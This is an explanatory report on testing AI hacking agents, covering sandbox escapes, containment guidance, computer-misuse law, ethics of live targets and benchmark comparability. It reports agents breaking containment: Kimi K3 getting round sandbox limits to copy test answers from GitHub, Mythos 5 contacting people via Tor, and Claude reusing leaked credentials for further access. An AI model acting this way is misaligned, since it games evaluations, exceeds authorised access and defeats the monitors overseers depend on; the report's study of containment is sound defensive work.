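A leak in a sandbox can make a test score unreliable even if it harms nobody. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied answers from GitHub, which the test should have made impossible.

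Several organisations favour controlled access as a compromise. The usual method is an allowlist, which lets an agent contact only the listed addresses. Anthropic permits connected tests of its unreleased models only after working with the tester to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

AISI's case shows why limiting agents to a list of approved websites may not be enough. A suitable list would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that Mythos 5 used to contact people. But a list that included GitHub, an obvious place to find hacking tools, might still have allowed the malicious proposal and the messages to other agents. The controls would also need to distinguish downloading a file from creating an account or posting. Giving agents a saved collection of tools instead would avoid this problem.

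### New guidance since September

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

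On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also recommend using infrastructure only once where possible, which would prevent one agent from leaving files there for the next.

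The agencies suggest placing canaries in the environment to reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have, even if other monitors miss it. These are decoys that an agent can touch only by crossing a boundary, not the marker strings that benchmark creators use to detect contamination. After a shutdown, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents.

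The practices also include sharing information about incidents and near misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices build on NIST's existing guidance for handling ordinary cybersecurity incidents. The practices are voluntary, so a tester can still report as little as Irregular did unless a law or contract requires more.

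The Australian Signals Directorate followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible advice after the experiments with Mythos 5. Irregular has also promised a white paper on best practices, but gave no publication date in its August account.

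## What do law and ethics allow on live targets?

Nobody meant the agents in the 2026 incidents to attack real organisations, but some researchers choose live targets deliberately. These researchers need permission from someone entitled to give it. Without it, a test can be a crime even if the researcher means well and causes no damage.

### Who can authorise a test?

Permission has to come from whoever has the right to control access to the system. This is usually the organisation that runs it, acting through a manager authorised to approve a test.

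Suppose an online shop lets researchers test an agent on its website. The shop can authorise attacks on the software it runs itself, but it may rent servers from a cloud company and use other firms for payments and deliveries. Those suppliers control their own systems, so the researchers need their permission too, unless the suppliers already allow customers to run such tests. If the agent finds a password for the delivery firm's system in the shop's files, using it would be an obvious next step in an attack, but the shop's permission doesn't cover that.

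The same applies to the shop's customers. The shop can ask the researchers to check whether customer records are exposed, but it can't authorise them to try a customer's password on that person's email account. A human tester would probably stop and ask before trying the password, but an agent may continue, so the researchers need to put the limits in the prompt and the network rules as well as the contract.

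A written agreement should list the permitted systems, dates and methods, and name someone who can stop the test at any time. It should also cover the company that hosts the model, because that company normally receives the agent's commands and whatever the target sends back.

### US law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which appears in the US Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Its first offence, which involves government secrets, applies to access "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". Other parts of the law use similar wording, including one that covers anyone who intentionally gains access in either way and obtains information from practically any computer connected to the internet.

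The law doesn't define "authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a police officer who had searched a police database in return for money. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. For example, anyone may read a public website, but that doesn't entitle them to use a flaw in the site to read its database.

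In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* gives three conditions. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, plan the work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer.

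The announcement doesn't mention AI agents, so it's unclear whether a test of one meets these conditions. If the main aim is to measure a model's ability, a prosecutor could argue that the researcher didn't access the system solely to investigate a flaw. The researcher could reply that the agent was looking for flaws and that the owner would learn about any it found.

Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough on its own for a federal charge. Prosecutors are to concentrate on people who had no right to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part they weren't allowed to use, such as another person's email. The policy doesn't protect anyone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner, even if they call it research.

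The policy is much weaker than a change in the law. Legal experts told the news site Krebs on Security that a researcher can't use it as a defence in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy also has no effect on private lawsuits under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that states have their own hacking laws, some of them broader than the federal one. The Justice Department has archived the announcement with a warning that it may be out of date, so researchers should check that the policy still applies before relying on it.

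### The UK and other countries

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. The offence doesn't require damage, and a separate offence covers acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer.

British security professionals have campaigned for years for a legal defence that covers good-faith work. In *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, Holmes (2026) argues that people risk legal action for reporting a flaw responsibly. He and other members of the House of Lords proposed adding such a defence to the Crime and Policing Bill.

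Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* gives a real example of this risk. Police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, a worldwide attack in 2017.

In May 2026, the government announced that it would reform the Act through a new National Security Bill. The announcement gives testers no legal protection, so they have to follow the law in force on the day of the test. The CyberUp Campaign, which has pressed for the reform, wants a defence for professionals whose work does more good than harm and who take all reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

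A 2025 Portuguese law protects some good-faith research even without the owner's explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or flood a service with traffic, and they have ten days after the problem is fixed to delete any data they obtained.

These conditions would complicate a test of an agent. The requirement to act only to find vulnerabilities raises the same question as the US policy, and the deletion rule could conflict with keeping complete logs for other researchers to check. Portuguese law might not protect someone who attacks a server in another country.

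CyberUp's report names eight countries and territories, including the US, that have legal protections for security professionals. According to Computer Weekly, these protections let them work without fear of prosecution. That is too optimistic if the US protection in question is the 2022 policy, which instructs federal prosecutors and doesn't bind the states.

Both the US and UK laws depend heavily on what a person knew and intended. Someone who points an agent at a stranger's website is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone whose agent escapes through an unnoticed fault. But the second person might still be sued for negligence, and would find it harder to claim the fault was unnoticed if similar ones had already caused well-known incidents.

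### An agent on 50 real websites

In an early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent on public websites and did not mention permission from the owners. They had first built isolated websites with 15 vulnerabilities. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, exploited 11 of these vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts.

They then looked for real websites that seemed likely to be vulnerable. They excluded sites with static pages or secure templates, and preferred older sites because these might no longer have anyone maintaining them. They ran the same agent on the remaining sites, of which there were about 50.

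GPT-4 found a cross-site scripting flaw on one site. Such a flaw lets an attacker place a script in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. The site didn't record personal information, so the researchers concluded that the flaw caused no concrete harm. They tried to contact the site's creator but couldn't find an address, so they kept the site's name secret.

These were sensible steps after the discovery, but the paper describes few precautions before it. The February 2024 version doesn't mention asking any owner for consent. The researchers presumably didn't have permission from the vulnerable site's creator, since they couldn't find a way to contact that person.

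The paper also doesn't describe any special limits on the agent during this part of the study. On the isolated sites, the agent had a browser, a command line and a prompt encouraging it to try different strategies. Its successful attacks there included repeatedly guessing passwords and uploading disguised files. On a real site, the same methods could lock out a user or leave unwanted files behind. Fang and colleagues may have prevented this, but readers can't tell from the paper.

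The researchers write in their impact statement that they used isolated websites to avoid affecting real systems or breaking the law. They did so in the main experiment, but they also ran the agent on 50 real sites. Their finding of no concrete harm concerns only the flaw on one of those sites, not what the agent may have done on the others.

None of this proves that the researchers broke the law. That would depend on what the agent did, where the servers were and whether any owner had agreed. Their attempt to report the flaw would support a claim of good faith, but they described no safeguards, which would weaken it.

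Happe and Cito describe the sites as "of undefined provenance". That criticism is slightly too broad, because Fang and colleagues give their selection criteria, but they don't explain where they found the candidates or how many they rejected. Choosing sites that looked abandoned made the agent more likely to find a flaw, but it also reduced the chance that anyone would notice damage, repair it or receive a warning about the flaw.

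The scientific benefit was small. The test showed that GPT-4 could find a flaw on a real website, but one success among about 50 selected sites is poor evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere. Nobody knows how many of the other sites were vulnerable, and other teams can't repeat the test without the list of sites. The researchers could have shown the same thing on sites whose owners had invited testing.

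### Four ways to choose a target

Bug-bounty programmes are one source of such invitations. A company publishes a list of systems that outsiders may test, sets rules for testing them and often pays for useful reports. The table compares this with the other main options:

| Target | Source of permission | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public website without consent | None | Legal action, damage to the site, and exposure of visitors' data |
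| Bug-bounty programme | The programme's published rules | The agent goes outside the rules or sends in many false reports |
| Consenting organisation | An agreement with that organisation | Disruption to staff, customers or suppliers who didn't agree to the test |
| Local container | The tester's own control of the computer | The agent reaches outside systems because the isolation fails |

AI agents already take part in bug bounties. Lee and colleagues mention that a system made by XBOW, the company behind the XBOW challenge set, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that hosts many bug bounty programmes. Individual programmes can set their own limits, so some companies on HackerOne may not welcome agents.

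A tester needs to read the platform's rules and the programme's, and to keep dated copies in case they change. Important points include whether the rules allow automated scanning, how many requests the agent may send, and whether the tester may publish the results. If the rules don't mention AI agents, the safest course is to ask, because permission to use an ordinary scanner may not cover a system that chooses its own next step.

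Even an agent that stays within the rules can burden a company with false reports, because someone there has to investigate each one. ARTEMIS produced several in the university study. A person should check an agent's findings before sending them to a company that hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

Training sites such as Hack The Box and TryHackMe invite users to attack their practice machines, but not the rest of the service. An agent that can't solve a task might instead attack the scoreboard, the login system or another user's machine, which would be as unauthorised as attacking any other website.

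A site may also restrict how people use its practice machines. The US policy makes a federal charge unlikely if the only offence is breaking the terms of service, but the site could still close the account or sue. Permission for one event may not cover the next. Hack The Box co-organised "AI vs Human" to let agents compete, but a tester can't assume that its other competitions accept them.

Testing a consenting organisation, the third option in the table, is the most realistic way to test with clear permission. If a company has no standing rules like those of the university in the ARTEMIS study, it can give testers the same legal protection in a contract.

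A local container avoids nearly all these questions. Commercial software may have licence terms that restrict testing or copying, and a tester who rents a cloud server must follow the provider's rules. The model's developer may also restrict its use for hacking. Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service didn't block their agent, but that doesn't show that OpenAI permitted the hacking.

### People who didn't agree to the test

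Even a lawful test can harm people who had no say in it. Lin and colleagues, who ran the ARTEMIS study, note that an attack on a database can change or delete records and a successful break-in can expose private information. The university could accept these risks for its own network, but it couldn't ask every student and member of staff for consent.

The researchers had people watch the agents and set up a procedure for reporting problems and stopping the test. Some risk remained, because a person can stop a harmful command only if they recognise it in time.

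Harm can also spread beyond the target. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude published a malicious package, which a security company downloaded and scanned for threats. According to Mondaq, this gave Claude login details, which it used to gain further access.

A less visible problem is that live tests can expose personal data. If an agent opens a customer record or an email, the text goes into its log and usually also to the company that hosts the model. Publishing the log could then expose the data again, even if the break-in was authorised. The ten professionals in the university study agreed to have their screens recorded, but they couldn't consent for other people whose information might appear on those screens.

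Testers can reduce the problem by planting invented records and asking the agent to find those. When this isn't possible, they can replace names, passwords and messages in the log with labels before sharing it. Other researchers can then still follow the agent's steps, although they can't check everything it saw. Deleting the most sensitive material early is probably worth the loss of evidence.

An ethics committee's approval helps with only some of these questions. These committees mainly protect research participants, and they cannot authorise an attack on someone else's computer.

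### Fairness to human competitors

Entering an agent in a live competition is unlikely to damage anyone's business, but it can take a place or a prize from a person. Lee and colleagues tried to limit this by having CTFusion use a single team account. They also report that the system sent fewer requests to the competition server than typical human participants do, partly because it downloaded each file only once.

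The single account doesn't fully remove the unfairness, because the team's official score combines everything its agents solve. A human team could fall behind the combined agents even if it would have beaten each one separately. Agents can also run for the whole event, while people have to sleep.

Lee and colleagues describe competitions as controlled, legal environments where everyone has consented to take part. This is a good reason to prefer competitions to real websites. But other teams may have entered expecting to compete only against people, and registering a team doesn't show that the organisers know it consists of AI agents.

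Researchers would solve most of this by asking the organisers beforehand. The organisers could leave the agents out of the official ranking or rank them separately, and the researchers could decline any prize. Some organisers might refuse, leaving fewer events to choose from, and those who accept agents may set different kinds of tasks. That could make the results less representative, but it is better than using other competitors as test subjects without their knowledge.

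### What to do with new flaws

An agent sometimes discovers a flaw that nobody knew about. The usual practice, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the owner or developer privately and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. The researchers in the university study did this.

Reporting a vulnerability is harder when nobody maintains the system. Fang and colleagues did not name the vulnerable website because they couldn't reach its creator. Naming it might have helped visitors avoid the site, but it would also have told attackers where to look, so secrecy was probably the better choice. When an owner doesn't reply, a hosting company or a national security agency can sometimes pass on a warning.

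The duty to report a flaw also applies to tests in local containers. If an agent finds an unknown flaw in the current version of a popular program, everyone who uses that program is at risk. The log of the successful run may show others how to attack those users, so the tester should keep it private until the developer has released a fix.

### Should researchers publish targets and solutions?

The main argument for publishing is that other teams can then repeat a test and find its mistakes, as Chen did in an audit. Lin and colleagues give another reason for releasing ARTEMIS, which is to let more defenders use AI security tools.

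Fang and colleagues, by contrast, withheld their full prompt, the names of the hacking guides they gave the agent and the detailed steps for reproducing the work, although they offered some of this to researchers on request. They argued that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the code, and that the danger of a full release outweighed its benefits. They also informed OpenAI before publication.

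They were partly concerned about cost. They estimated that an attack with GPT-4 cost about $10 per website, including failures, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. The human figure was a rough estimate based on five attempts of 20 minutes each. Still, an agent that many people can run at once could make attacks cheaper, and thousands of old websites may never be fixed.

Secrecy gave only limited protection. Fang and colleagues reported that such an agent needs as few as 85 lines of code with standard tools, so a capable attacker could have written one without their help. Secrecy also prevented other researchers from checking the results. Happe and Cito found only broad descriptions of the 15 test vulnerabilities, which aren't enough to rebuild the websites.

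The risk depends largely on what researchers publish. A container with a flaw that developers fixed years ago adds little danger if attack code is already public, as it is for many entries in Vulhub. A complete solution adds more danger when it turns a vague public description into a reliable attack, particularly if many organisations haven't installed the fix. A general-purpose agent may be riskier still, since people can use it against systems outside the benchmark. Researchers should keep an unfixed flaw private until a fix is available, but the case for withholding an agent is less clear because it can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

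Researchers can also release a benchmark in stages. They might publish the target and its oracle first, then add the solution once most users have had time to update. Until then, they could share the solution privately with teams that need to check the target. But the original researchers would decide who gets access, and they may reject a critic's request or stop answering after they move to other work. An independent archive with written access rules would make either problem less likely.

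## Can results be compared across years and between teams?

Once a target and its oracle are public, a second team can run the same test. The two teams' scores may still differ for reasons unrelated to the models, because a score also depends on the scaffold, target version, budget and safeguards.

### Fifteen systems with the same model

Peng and colleagues compared scaffolds by running 13 open-source agent systems and two simple baselines on 22 XBOW tasks, all with the same model, DeepSeek v3.2. Each system attempted every task twice. Each success earned two points on the nine easy tasks, three on the nine medium ones and five on the four hard ones, so the maximum over both attempts was 130.

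The scores ranged from 18 for PentestGPT to 88 for a system called CTFSOLVER, with a median of 55. The baselines were two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with a short prompt and a terminal. They scored 72 and 69, both higher than nine of the 13 specialised systems. PentestGPT's low score is weak evidence about the original 2023 tool, because Peng and colleagues used a version that other developers had modified to work without a human operator.

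Some scaffolds did better with a part removed. Six of the systems could search a knowledge base of attack techniques, and the researchers reran them without it. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57. In the logs, Cruiser kept trying variations on example passwords from the knowledge base instead of finding the right one, so it often failed at the login page.

Cruiser's gain was seven more successes in 44 runs, six of them on easy tasks. It had completed a search of the knowledge base in only nine runs, so the removal may not explain the whole gain. The other five systems' totals each changed by at most two successes. LuaN1ao rose from 83 to 90 and XBow-Comp fell from 77 to 71, but with two attempts per task, changes of this size could easily be luck.

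Peng and colleagues also tried five models in two of the scaffolds:

| Model | Score with XBow-Comp | Score with CTFSOLVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, reasoning version | 68 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

Gemini came second with one scaffold and fourth with the other, so a team that used only one scaffold could have misjudged which model was better. GPT-5.2's score of 55 is partly due to a poor fit with the scaffold. XBow-Comp ends the task after any reply that doesn't call a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped after about 20 of its 100 allowed rounds.

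The researchers describe the conditions as identical, but they kept each system's own round limit if it had one. Gemini solved no hard tasks with CTFSOLVER, which they attribute mainly to the limit. In one case, Gemini reached it after finding the flaw. With XBow-Comp's longer limit, Gemini earned 15 points on the hard tasks. The scaffolds differ in other ways too, but the comparison is partly between round limits.

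### What breaks a trend

Benchmarks often stop being useful because the best models solve every task in them. On Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic reported success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The last two are indistinguishable on this test, although Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's range The Last Ones.

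Developers then replace the test, which ends the series. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5's hacking ability in web security, cryptography, attacks on compiled programs, reverse engineering and networks, and ran Cybench separately. None of these tests appears in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published with the model in July 2026 to describe its tests and safeguards. Readers therefore can't measure progress in hacking by comparing the two models' cards.

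Even recent tests soon become too easy for the best models. Anthropic reported four hacking evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. For Opus 5, a month later, it added two new tests and dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, because the best models were close to the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same reason for retiring CVE-Bench and OpenAI's internal CTF tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published the benchmark.

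Repairs to a benchmark change scores too. The stricter oracles in CVE-Bench v2.0 reduced some agents' success rates. OpenAI found a different fault in SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. The public oracle couldn't reliably trace an attack to the faulty source files, and this put a ceiling on scores. OpenAI added an agent that reads the log and checks whether repairing those files stops the attack. OpenAI also used the May 2026 version of the benchmark, while the latest version includes Linux tasks. Two results labelled "SEC-bench Pro" may therefore come from different tasks and oracles.

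Testers may also leave tasks out. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks because of limits in its infrastructure. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attack campaigns, Mythos 5 had an average success rate of 47.0% across the nine challenges Anthropic used. Irregular tested Astra on ten and reported 59%. If the nine are among the ten, Astra's rate without the extra challenge would be between 54% and 66%, still above Mythos 5's. The extra challenge therefore can't explain the gap, though differences in scaffold or budget might.

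Time and token limits vary widely, including in tests outside security. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research group Epoch AI raised its token limit for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from 100,000 to one million. It also found turn limits of 50 to 250 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose leaderboard states no token limit. A later model tested with larger limits may score higher without being more capable.

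Direct measurements of how hardware affects hacking scores are hard to find, but *ReproBench* provides indirect evidence. It ran all its tests on a single ARM computer, which happened to have the same type of processor as the Xiaomi router. A team with an Intel-type computer would have to emulate that router and might record fewer successes.

Older models disappear or change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unavailable by the time Lee and colleagues ran their follow-up experiment on remembered solutions. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they may not match the figures it published at launch.

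Contamination can raise scores even when everything the tester controls stays the same. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI acknowledges that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the 100% score, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

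noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's results on that newer set as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100% to 39.0% isn't a measure of contamination, because the flaws are different and the scoring may be too. The original score gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI discusses the newer results in terms of complete attacks. The gap between Astra and Sol on the newer set is better evidence of progress.

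### Two laboratories, one benchmark

Two teams can report different quantities under the same name. OpenAI and Anthropic both give a "Cap" percentage for ExploitBench. This is the share of the benchmark's 16 achievements that a model reaches, averaged over the 41 flaws. OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw. Anthropic also made five but calculated the percentage from three of them, chosen at random.

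The difference can be large. Suppose a model reaches a certain achievement in 30% of attempts, each independent of the others. It will reach it at least once in three attempts with probability

$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$

and at least once in five with probability

$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$

Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 is 70%. noze's table lists a 70% figure, apparently the same one, in a row with 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. Given the number of attempts, chance probably can't explain Astra's lead, but it could explain the 8.5-point gap between Sol and Opus 5.

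Anthropic's 70% also comes from runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. These prompts raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 achievements per attempt. Anthropic had increased the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that slow reasoning wouldn't prevent the model from using all 300 turns. OpenAI changed its scoring method and infrastructure after its previous card, and reports that the changes together raised scores slightly.

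The laboratories' results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, are no easier to compare. Anthropic limited runs to two or six hours. OpenAI set no time limit but capped the number of tokens, and used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline. Both required the agent to obtain a secret flag and asked a language model to judge whether the attack had used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was always the model under test, so a difference in scores between two Claude models may partly reflect a difference in how they judge. Using one judge for all the models would avoid this.

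### Three successes in ten, or six

Even when two tests match in every detail, chance can separate the scores. The two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones are a useful example, with three successes in ten attempts for one and six in ten for the other. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

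$\dfrac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96. Three successes in ten runs give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the versions differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts from the nine successes in all 20 runs. If the versions were equally capable, the nine would fall among the two groups of ten by chance. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, and 62,120 of them give a split at least as uneven as three and six:

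$p = \dfrac{62{,}120}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37$

A gap this large would therefore appear in about 37% of such experiments even with no real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the newer version is better. The 37% is not the probability that the versions are equal. The result doesn't show that they are similar either, because an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the older version to 60 in favour of the newer one.

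A tester would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt when it tested Opus 5 on its ranges. At that limit, the 84 runs could use 8.4 billion tokens, close to the roughly 10 billion that Peng and colleagues used for their whole study.

The example also shows how little smaller disagreements can matter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on the same range, while another report gives three. The interval for two successes is about 6% to 51%, so correcting the count would hardly change what can be concluded about the model.

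More attempts on one range can't show how well a model would do on another. In a benchmark with many tasks, two attempts at the same task are also not independent. Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.20 for the change from 17 successes to 24 if Cruiser's 44 runs are treated as independent. The logs, which show how the passwords misled the model, are more persuasive than the rise in the score.

Some tests produce a score for each run, such as the share of known flaws an agent finds. For these, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation, along with Welch's t-test, which allows one agent to vary more than the other. They also recommend Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means divided by their typical spread:

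$d = \dfrac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$

This helps to distinguish a large but uncertain difference from a small one. But with only three runs of each agent, $d$ is very uncertain, so a large value doesn't make up for a lack of runs. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reporting an agent's worst result and how often it makes serious security errors, because an average can hide both.

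### How to link two versions

A benchmark built on real software vulnerabilities has to change as software does. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare it to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison and adding a live set drawn from recent vulnerabilities and competitions. Statisticians can change the basket and keep the index comparable over time because they price the old and new baskets for the same period. The equivalent for a benchmark is to run the same model on the old and new versions.

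Suppose a team tests model A on version 1, then tightens the oracle and tests model B on version 2. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30%, after a rerun |
| B | Not tested | 50% |
| C | 35% | 33%, after a rerun |

On version 2, B scores 50% and A scores 30%, so B leads by 20 percentage points. Comparing B's score with A's old 40% would show a gain of only 10 points, because version 2 is harder. The team should use the same scaffold, budget and safeguards for both models, and run both enough times, since chance in A's rerun affects the comparison as much as chance in B's result.

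Subtracting 10 points from every old score would be unsafe. Model C loses only two points on version 2, perhaps because it rarely took advantage of the loose oracle, and it moves ahead of A. No single conversion fits both A and C, so a fourth model's old score can't be translated reliably. Rerunning several old models at least shows how much the effect of the change varies.

Irregular followed this method when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, its test of attacks on real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Anthropic likewise gave results for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench when it added that test to its card for Opus 5. Neither comparison depends on the new test being as hard as an old one.

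If model A is no longer available, the team's options depend on what it saved. If only the oracle has changed, the team can apply the new oracle to A's stored attacks and logs, as long as they contain the necessary evidence. If only some tasks have changed, the team can compare A and B on the unchanged tasks, but it needs A's result for each task, not just the average, and must run B under A's old conditions.

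When neither is possible, the team can use a third model, D, that it once tested alongside A, as a bridge between A and B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that D scored five points more than A on version 1, and B scores 15 points more than D on version 2. B is probably better than A, but the combined 20-point gap is a rough estimate, because the gap between A and D might have been different on version 2. Each extra bridge adds another source of error. Without a suitable bridge, the honest course is to start a new series and leave a visible break in the chart.

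Teams can prepare for this by including a model with downloadable weights in every round of testing. They can store the weights and the software that runs them, so no company can withdraw or update the model. The model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it only needs to solve some tasks and fail others.

### What a report should record

A reader needs enough detail to see which parts of two tests differ. The table lists ten items that a report should record and compares them with what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about the hacking tests in two of their 2026 system cards:

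| Item to record | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image digests | None, though it identifies some benchmark versions | None, though it names the nine CyScenarioBench challenges |
| Processor architecture | Not stated | Not stated |
| Network policy | Offline for ExploitGym and Irregular's tests; web access in expert-led tests | Not stated for its own tests |
| Scaffold and version | Codex for expert-led tests, without a version number | The creators' scaffold for ExploitBench, with a list of changes but no version number |
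| Exact model | Model name; older models may be later versions | Model name; AISI tested early snapshots |
| Safeguards | Off for the highest hacking scores | Off |
| Budgets | A token cap for ExploitGym, but its size isn't in the text | Turn and time limits for ExploitBench, time limits for ExploitGym |
| Number of runs | Five per flaw on ExploitBench, up to four per task on SRE-Bench | Five per flaw on ExploitBench, five per crash category in a Firefox test |
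| Oracle checks | Detailed, including the fault in SEC-bench Pro | Detailed, including that the tested model judges ExploitGym results |
| Logs | Not published with the card | Not published with the card |

Both cards explain fairly well what counts as a success, but they give much less detail about the computers and files used in the tests. Another team could therefore understand most of the scores but would struggle to reproduce them. Anthropic is clearer about its limits on ExploitBench, and OpenAI is clearer about network access.

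The safeguards entry matters to anyone who uses the released product. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task it could otherwise solve, so an outside team could get a lower score without having made a mistake. Teams should count refusals separately, because leaving them out of the average makes the model look more useful to an attacker than it was, and counting them as ordinary failures makes it look less skilled than it was.

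The record should also include the edition of the card. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because of a faulty configuration. It noted the correction in a change log, but a reader with an earlier copy would have the wrong figures.

Laboratories have good reasons to withhold private tasks and any logs that reveal unfixed flaws, but they could publish most of the items on the list without that risk. For example, they could publish the digests of private images without revealing their contents, so readers could check whether two cards used the same files. Publishing complete logs is also practical for tests on training tasks. Peng and colleagues released the complete logs from a study that spent about $2,500 on model fees.
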